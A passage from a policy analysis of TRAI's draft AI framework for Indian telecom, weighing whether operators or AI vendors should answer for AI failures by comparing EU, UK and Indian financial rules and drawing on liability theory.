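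Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to demand documents and, in limited circumstances, source code directly from the vendor. A vendor outside the EU will need a representative inside it. Fines for breaching the main duties of providers or deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines do not cover the rule on written agreements, so the penalty for breaking that rule depends on national law.

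The Act also requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident to tell the provider first and then the authorities, and the provider must file its own report. The usual deadline is 15 days, or two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The village outage ended within hours, so it would probably not meet that definition. TRAI's grades could cover many more network failures, depending on where TRAI sets the thresholds.

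### Liability for defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly decides who compensates an injured person, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, which is in doubt under India's consumer law. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, without proof of negligence, and so must the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as a maker.

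The directive would still help few people after a telecom failure. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. Like India's consumer law, it does not cover purely financial loss, so none of the 24,000 customers in the earlier outage could claim for lost service or wages alone. The telecom company could not use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim.

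A vendor cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, but businesses can still divide the cost between themselves. Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small software company's software into its product can agree not to recover from that company any compensation it pays. The injured person can still sue the software company.

### What TRAI's draft lacks and adds

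The draft's main gap compared with the banking and British rules is that it doesn't prescribe contract terms. If TRAI or the DoT required every operator to obtain audit rights and early warnings from vendors, a vendor that refused would lose every Indian operator as a customer, not just one. The RBI's list of terms would be the easiest to adopt because it already works within Indian contract law, but TRAI would have to add terms on model updates, cover rented software, and give operators time to change existing contracts.

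The draft's main addition is its breadth. It would require checks on every AI system in an operator's network and services, including products that the RBI's outsourcing rules exclude and systems that the EU does not consider high-risk. It would also address unfair outcomes, which Britain's security rules do not cover. The RBI's new guidance is similarly broad, but TRAI's draft also includes a duty to report serious AI failures to the regulator, which press accounts of the RBI's guidance do not mention.

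The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who answers | Prescribed contract terms | Regulator's reach to the vendor | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAI's draft; not binding | Operator | None reported | Very limited | None reported |
| SEBI regulation 16C; in force | The company using the AI, "solely" | None | None under this rule | Loss of registration |
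| RBI outsourcing directions; in force | Bank | Detailed list for important IT services | Inspection, through the bank's contract | Fines; limits on new business |
| RBI model-risk guidance; issued 3 December 2026 | The financial company using the model | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| India's data protection act; main duties from May 2027 | The company in charge of the data | A valid contract with security safeguards | Can summon evidence | Up to ₹250 crore |
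| UK telecom security regulations; in force | Operator | Required subjects, with details in a code | Can demand information | Up to 10% of relevant turnover |
| EU AI Act; listed high-risk uses from December 2027 | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | Written agreement between provider and component suppliers | Direct | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Product Liability Directive; products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Maker of the product or component | None, but no opting out of liability to injured people | Through the courts | Compensation, not a fine |

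## Whether the operator is the right party to answer

Press accounts give TRAI's reasons for regulating AI in telecom, but not its reasons for placing the duty on the operator rather than the vendor. The best case for that choice has four premises:

1. The operator decides which AI to use, what to let it do and when to switch it off.
2. TRAI can readily reach only the operator.
3. Subscribers harmed by AI need one company to turn to.
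4. An operator under pressure from TRAI will pass that pressure on to its vendors by contract.

The case for making the operator answer depends heavily on its contracts with vendors. If those contracts let vendors ignore pressure from the operator, subscribers would still know whom to call, but the software would be no safer.

### What operators and officials have said

Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no comments on the draft from operators, COAI, vendors or civil society groups, so their positions on the accountability clause are unknown. Some of them had spoken about AI in telecom before TRAI published the draft.

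At a session of the AI Impact Summit in February, TRAI member M P Tangirala said that AI decisions affect customers who never deal with a model directly. According to Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026), he added that responsibility for the integrity of those decisions "ultimately remains with the telecom service providers". Julian Gorman of the GSMA, the global trade body for mobile operators, told the same session that regulation should focus on outcomes, because rules about particular services hold back innovation. Gorman was talking about scams, and an operator could agree with him and still object to answering for outcomes that a vendor caused.

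The fullest statement from an operator is four years old. Reliance Jio (2022) told TRAI that it was too early for AI legislation and asked for a light-touch, risk-based approach. It argued that licence conditions and existing rules already covered most telecom risks, and it opposed a separate AI regulator. That suggests Jio might have found the accountability clause unnecessary, but it does not show what Jio thinks now. The company also wanted TRAI to wait for a data protection law, which India has since passed.

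Jio's submission said that explaining an AI system should not mean opening its code or making technical disclosures. A vendor could quote this when refusing to show Jio how a model works.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the best-known economic answer to this kind of question in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost.

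Suppose a vendor sells the same traffic-management system to four operators, and a hidden defect would cost each of them an expected ₹2 crore a year. The vendor could find the defect by spending ₹1 crore on better tests. Each operator could find it for ₹60 lakh, but together they would spend ₹2.4 crore. The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider because it has to do the work only once.

The answer changes if the failure comes from a clash between the system and another company's energy-saving feature. The vendor might have to spend ₹80 lakh studying each network, while an operator's engineers could run the test for ₹20 lakh. So the principle favours holding vendors responsible for defects in their products, and operators for how they choose, configure and supervise those products.

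In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked instead who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. This test is more favourable to TRAI's draft because, although the vendor may know how to fix the defect, the operator knows which villages have no backup cell and how much an outage there would matter.

Where the duty starts might also matter little. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) showed that if parties can bargain at no cost, they will reach the efficient result whoever is legally liable. In the example, the vendor could charge each operator an extra ₹25 lakh to pay for the better tests, which would save each operator ₹35 lakh. No operator would pay the full ₹1 crore, since its own tests cost less. A duty on all four at once makes the cheaper bargain more likely.

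These theories are about who should pay for a loss, whereas the draft is about who should answer for it. Answering to TRAI would take up an operator's staff time and cause it some embarrassment. That gives the operator a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than having to pay for the whole loss.

### Controlling a model the operator cannot inspect

An operator has little control over the inner workings of a closed model, and may not know who helped to make it. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) for the point beyond which a company can no longer see along its own supply chain. An operator knows who sold it a chatbot, for example, but may not know who supplied the data used to train the underlying model.

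The operator can still control how it uses the model. In the earlier village outage, the limit of 20 cells per round contained the damage before anyone understood what had gone wrong. The India AI Governance Guidelines similarly recommend circuit breakers or automatic limits for high-speed trading, where people are too slow to check each decision.

Operators also see results that vendors don't. If a fraud model wrongly blocks SIM cards and most of them belong to migrant workers, the vendor may never learn this, but the operator can see it in its customer records and complaints.

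Reliance Jio suggested in 2022 that the right balance between accuracy and explainability depends on how much harm a system could do. An operator buying AI could apply this by accepting an opaque model to forecast traffic but not to disconnect customers.

None of this helps much with a rare defect that no test has triggered. The operator's only sure protection against such a defect is not to use the system, and it does not always have that choice. TRAI has already ordered operators to use AI against spam, so they can choose the filter but must use one. The premise that operators are in control is therefore sound for how they use AI, but much weaker for how vendors design it.

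### The limits of TRAI's reach

TRAI has little power over vendors under the current TRAI Act. Parliament could amend the Act, so this limit doesn't show that vendors shouldn't be accountable for the AI they supply.

A better argument for starting with the operator is that, according to the national guidelines, India generally has sector regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same language model might answer an operator's billing queries and help a school mark homework. TRAI has good reason to care about the billing queries but no reason to supervise the model as a whole.

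Starting with the operator also saves time. Khaitan & Co give the example of an AI misdiagnosing a patient, where it would be hard to tell whether the developer or the hospital that bought the system was at fault. If TRAI had to decide who was at fault in an outage before anyone had to respond, arguments over that question could delay the investigation by months.

This is a reason for the operator to answer first, but not to be the only company that answers. According to PIB, the national accountability principle covers developers as well as deployers. The Pioneer reported that Lahoti's September speech addressed technology companies as well as operators.

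### One company for subscribers to turn to

The strongest argument for the draft is subscribers' needs. Lahoti said in the same speech that consumers' trust depends partly on confidence in "effective redressal when something goes wrong". The national guidelines recommend that organisations deploying AI offer complaint channels that are easy to find, work in several languages and respond within a reasonable time. A model developer with no record of an operator's subscribers could hardly offer such channels.

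A critic could reply that subscribers need only a single point of contact, so the operator could take the complaint while the vendor remained responsible for the failure. Card payments work a bit like this, since a cardholder disputes a payment with their own bank, which can then recover the money through the merchant's bank. But the card networks' rules bind all the banks in advance, and operators and AI vendors have no such common rules. An operator that was only a point of contact might therefore just forward the complaint and wait.

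TRAI can therefore reasonably require the operator to handle each complaint until it is resolved. This argument still allows TRAI to question the vendor at the same time, and the subscriber would not need to know.

Having one company to turn to also carries a risk for subscribers, because an operator that must answer for every wrongly blocked number has a reason to decide that the block was correct. Subscribers would still need someone outside the company, such as a consumer commission, to review that decision.

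### Vendors that can refuse an operator's terms

The weakest part of the case is the assumption that operators can pass the pressure on to vendors. A cloud company with annual sales above $100 billion would barely notice the loss of one ₹40 crore contract. Few companies besides Nokia and Ericsson can supply a national mobile network, and replacing their equipment takes years. In the foreword to the national guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote that control of computing power, data and models is limited to "a few global players".

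A start-up, on the other hand, may agree to almost any terms to win Airtel as a customer. The vendors that give operators the best contractual protection could therefore be the ones least able to pay. Operators could also have the weakest protection where a vendor's failure would do the most damage.

A rule for the whole industry would strengthen operators' position in negotiations with vendors, because a vendor that refused its terms would risk losing business across India. Operators might breach competition law if they agreed among themselves to demand the same terms, but they would avoid that problem if TRAI or the DoT prescribed the terms.

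So far as press accounts show, however, the draft prescribes no terms and sets no fine. An operator under little pressure has little reason to press its vendors. It might ask a large vendor for logs, accept a refusal and record that it had asked. For an open-weight model downloaded from the internet, there may be nobody to ask.

Operators can also put pressure on vendors without a contract term by buying from someone else. That could work well for chatbots, which many companies sell, but would be slow for software built into a radio network.

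### The same defect at every operator

If Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and BSNL all bought the same traffic-management system, one bad update could disrupt all four networks. Each operator would have to answer for its own outage, even though one vendor mistake caused all four. Subscribers could not avoid the disruption by switching operators.

Each operator might have chosen the same product because it was the best available. That was sensible for each company, but together their choices left the country dependent on one vendor, and no operator can solve that alone. The national guidelines list disruption caused by market concentration among the systemic risks of AI.

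Separate testing by each operator offers some protection against missed defects. If each of the four operators has a 50% chance of finding a defect, and their tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is about 6%. If they rely on one shared audit with the same chance of finding it, the chance of missing it is 50%. Shared audits are cheaper, but they reduce the number of independent checks.

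The separate tests protect everyone only if the operator that finds the defect warns the others. Press accounts mention no duty to do so. TRAI might spot the pattern from incident reports, but by then several networks would already have failed. It also would not receive reports of moderate- or low-severity incidents. The national guidelines propose a national AI incident database that could draw on databases kept by sector regulators. That would help if a bank and an operator used the same faulty model.

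Sharing is also increasing within companies. Mathan Babu Kasilingam, who oversees technology security and data privacy at Vodafone Idea, told the February summit that businesses are moving from separate AI projects to common platforms. He explained, according to Digital Watch, that infrastructure accounts for 80–90% of the cost of AI. A common platform saves money, but a fault in it could affect the network, the call centre and fraud checks at once.

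The premises of the case for the draft do not rebut this objection. Operators can prepare fallbacks for their own networks, but only the vendor knows who all its customers are, and only a public authority can look after the whole sector's resilience.

### Avoiding AI or building it in-house

Operators might respond to the draft by using less AI, including AI that helps their customers. Suppose an operator has ten outages a year without AI. A fault-prediction model reduces the total to four, but causes one of those four. Subscribers are much better off, but the operator now has an AI incident to record.

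Since the operator must also meet TRAI's ordinary service-quality standards, it would probably keep this model. The danger is greater for uses whose benefits TRAI doesn't measure, such as a chatbot that helps customers in a language few call centre staff speak. Baburajan expects the framework could require more spending on risk management, internal audits, cyber security and training. For a modest product, those costs could outweigh the benefit.

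There is some evidence that operators adopt AI willingly when it solves a problem for them. Gorman said the GSMA had collected more than 40 cases of Asia-Pacific operators acting successfully against scams without any regulation requiring it. But those cases do not show how operators behave when a regulator holds them accountable for the results.

TRAI could reduce the risk by requiring less of operators for low-risk systems. Its earlier approach, as Digital Watch describes it, similarly combined self-regulation for low-risk uses with stricter obligations for high-risk ones. The national guidelines also recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new AI with some legal immunity if they publish what they tested and what risks they found.

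Operators might instead build more AI themselves. This would give them no legal advantage under the accountability clause, which treats in-house and purchased systems alike. The practical advantage is that an operator always has access to its own logs and decides when to update its own software, but it would give up any claim against a vendor.

In-house AI would not necessarily be safer, because a vendor that serves 30 networks has seen more failures than any one operator. In its 2022 submission, Reliance Jio listed limited expertise, poor access to good data and a lack of infrastructure as common obstacles to adopting AI. Jio could probably overcome them, but a local internet provider could not. Large operators might therefore build more of their AI while small ones continued to buy standard products, which would at least reduce the number of defects common to the whole industry.

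### Taking the blame for a vendor's mistake

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 and argues that the person closest to the controls can similarly end up protecting the technology's reputation.

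An operator could take the blame for a vendor in this way. After the village outage, newspapers would name the operator, while its contract with the vendor might keep the vendor's role in the failure confidential. The vendor could then sell the same system elsewhere with its reputation intact. Inside the operator, the blame might fall on the designated officer who approved the system or an engineer who confirmed one of its changes.

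TRAI could reply that an operator can answer for a failure without being at fault. The operator can report, with evidence, that an untested update caused the outage. This reply works only if TRAI takes the explanation seriously when considering a penalty, as the Supreme Court's dropped-call ruling suggests it should, and if the explanation reaches the vendor's other customers. TRAI could publish the causes of serious incidents and name the product involved, after giving the vendor a chance to respond. The vendor would then have a reputation to protect even where its contract capped its liability.

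The objection to holding operators accountable is strongest when the operator had no realistic alternative and no way to find the defect, and weak when it bought a cheap product, skipped the tests and ignored the alarms. A fair rule has to distinguish between these cases.

### Graded liability in the national guidelines

The committee that drafted the national guidelines recommended grading each company's liability by what the company does, how risky the system is and "whether due diligence was observed".

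In the village outage, the functions are fairly clear. The vendor wrote and installed the update, and the operator ran the network. The risk was high because the system could cut off whole villages. As for diligence, the vendor took 90 minutes to pass on its alarm, while the operator had limited each round of changes to 20 cells and blocked further commands once it knew. On these facts, most of the responsibility would fall on the vendor. The operator's share would be larger if it had removed the 20-cell limit to save time.

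The committee also accepted that AI may cause harm "despite reasonable precautions". It noted that an RBI committee had recommended tolerance of first-time or one-off errors in finance, but it left enforcement strategy to each sector's regulator. TRAI could therefore treat a careful operator's first incident leniently without departing from the national guidelines.

Graded liability is still only a principle. The committee did not weight its three factors or say who would apply them, so one arbitrator could put the vendor's share of liability for an outage at 50% and another could put it at 90%. The guidelines' action plan lists clear liability regimes as a short-term priority, and the guidelines recommend clarifying how existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act, apply to developers, deployers and users.

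The principle of graded liability is compatible with TRAI's accountability clause if the clause determines only who must explain a failure to TRAI, and graded liability determines who bears the consequences. They would conflict if TRAI fined operators for vendors' mistakes without considering how careful each company had been.

### Other ways to divide the duty

TRAI could give careful operators a defence. An operator would still have to report and investigate every serious incident, but it would avoid a penalty if it could show that it had tested the system, limited what it could do, monitored it and acted promptly on warnings. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act already gives intermediaries, including telecom operators, a similar protection. They are generally not liable for content that others send through them, provided they observe due diligence and meet other conditions.

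The defence would be easy to add, and would suit a draft that TRAI says should bring "clarity, predictability and accountability". But it might lead operators to collect documents instead of testing properly. TRAI could guard against this by asking what the operator did with the documents. If a test report showed a fault and the operator filed it without acting, the report would count against the operator.

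Certification would place more of the work on vendors. An approved laboratory could test a product once, and each operator would then need to check only its own settings and network. For product defects, this follows Calabresi's principle, and it would help small operators most. But a certificate applies to one version of a product, so it would be least useful for cloud models that change often. If the laboratory missed a defect, certification could also give every operator false confidence in the product.

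A third approach would divide the duties by function. The vendor would answer for its design, tests and updates, and the operator for its settings and supervision. This fits both graded liability and the economic theory better than the present draft does. But companies tend to disagree about where one function ends and another begins. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), and found that many saw possible harms as outside their part of the work. If TRAI divided the duties, it would still need one company to respond first while the companies disputed who was responsible.

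Imposing duties directly on vendors would reach the companies that can fix defects for all their customers at once. In 2023, TRAI recommended a risk-based framework for every sector, which could have covered vendors, but the government has not adopted it. A broad law would take years to write and might lead some foreign vendors to withhold products from India.

A shorter list of vendor duties would be easier to justify: warning every Indian operator that uses a product about a known serious defect, preserving the records after a failure, and answering TRAI's questions. Only the vendor can do these things, or it can do them far more cheaply than its customers can. TRAI could not impose these duties on unlicensed vendors under its present powers, so it would need help from Parliament or, for telecom equipment, the DoT.

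TRAI can improve the draft without waiting for those changes. It could keep the operator as the first company to answer, add the due-diligence defence, and ask operators to report which vendors refused to provide information about high-risk systems. If operators kept reporting the same few vendors, TRAI would have good evidence for asking Parliament to regulate vendors directly.
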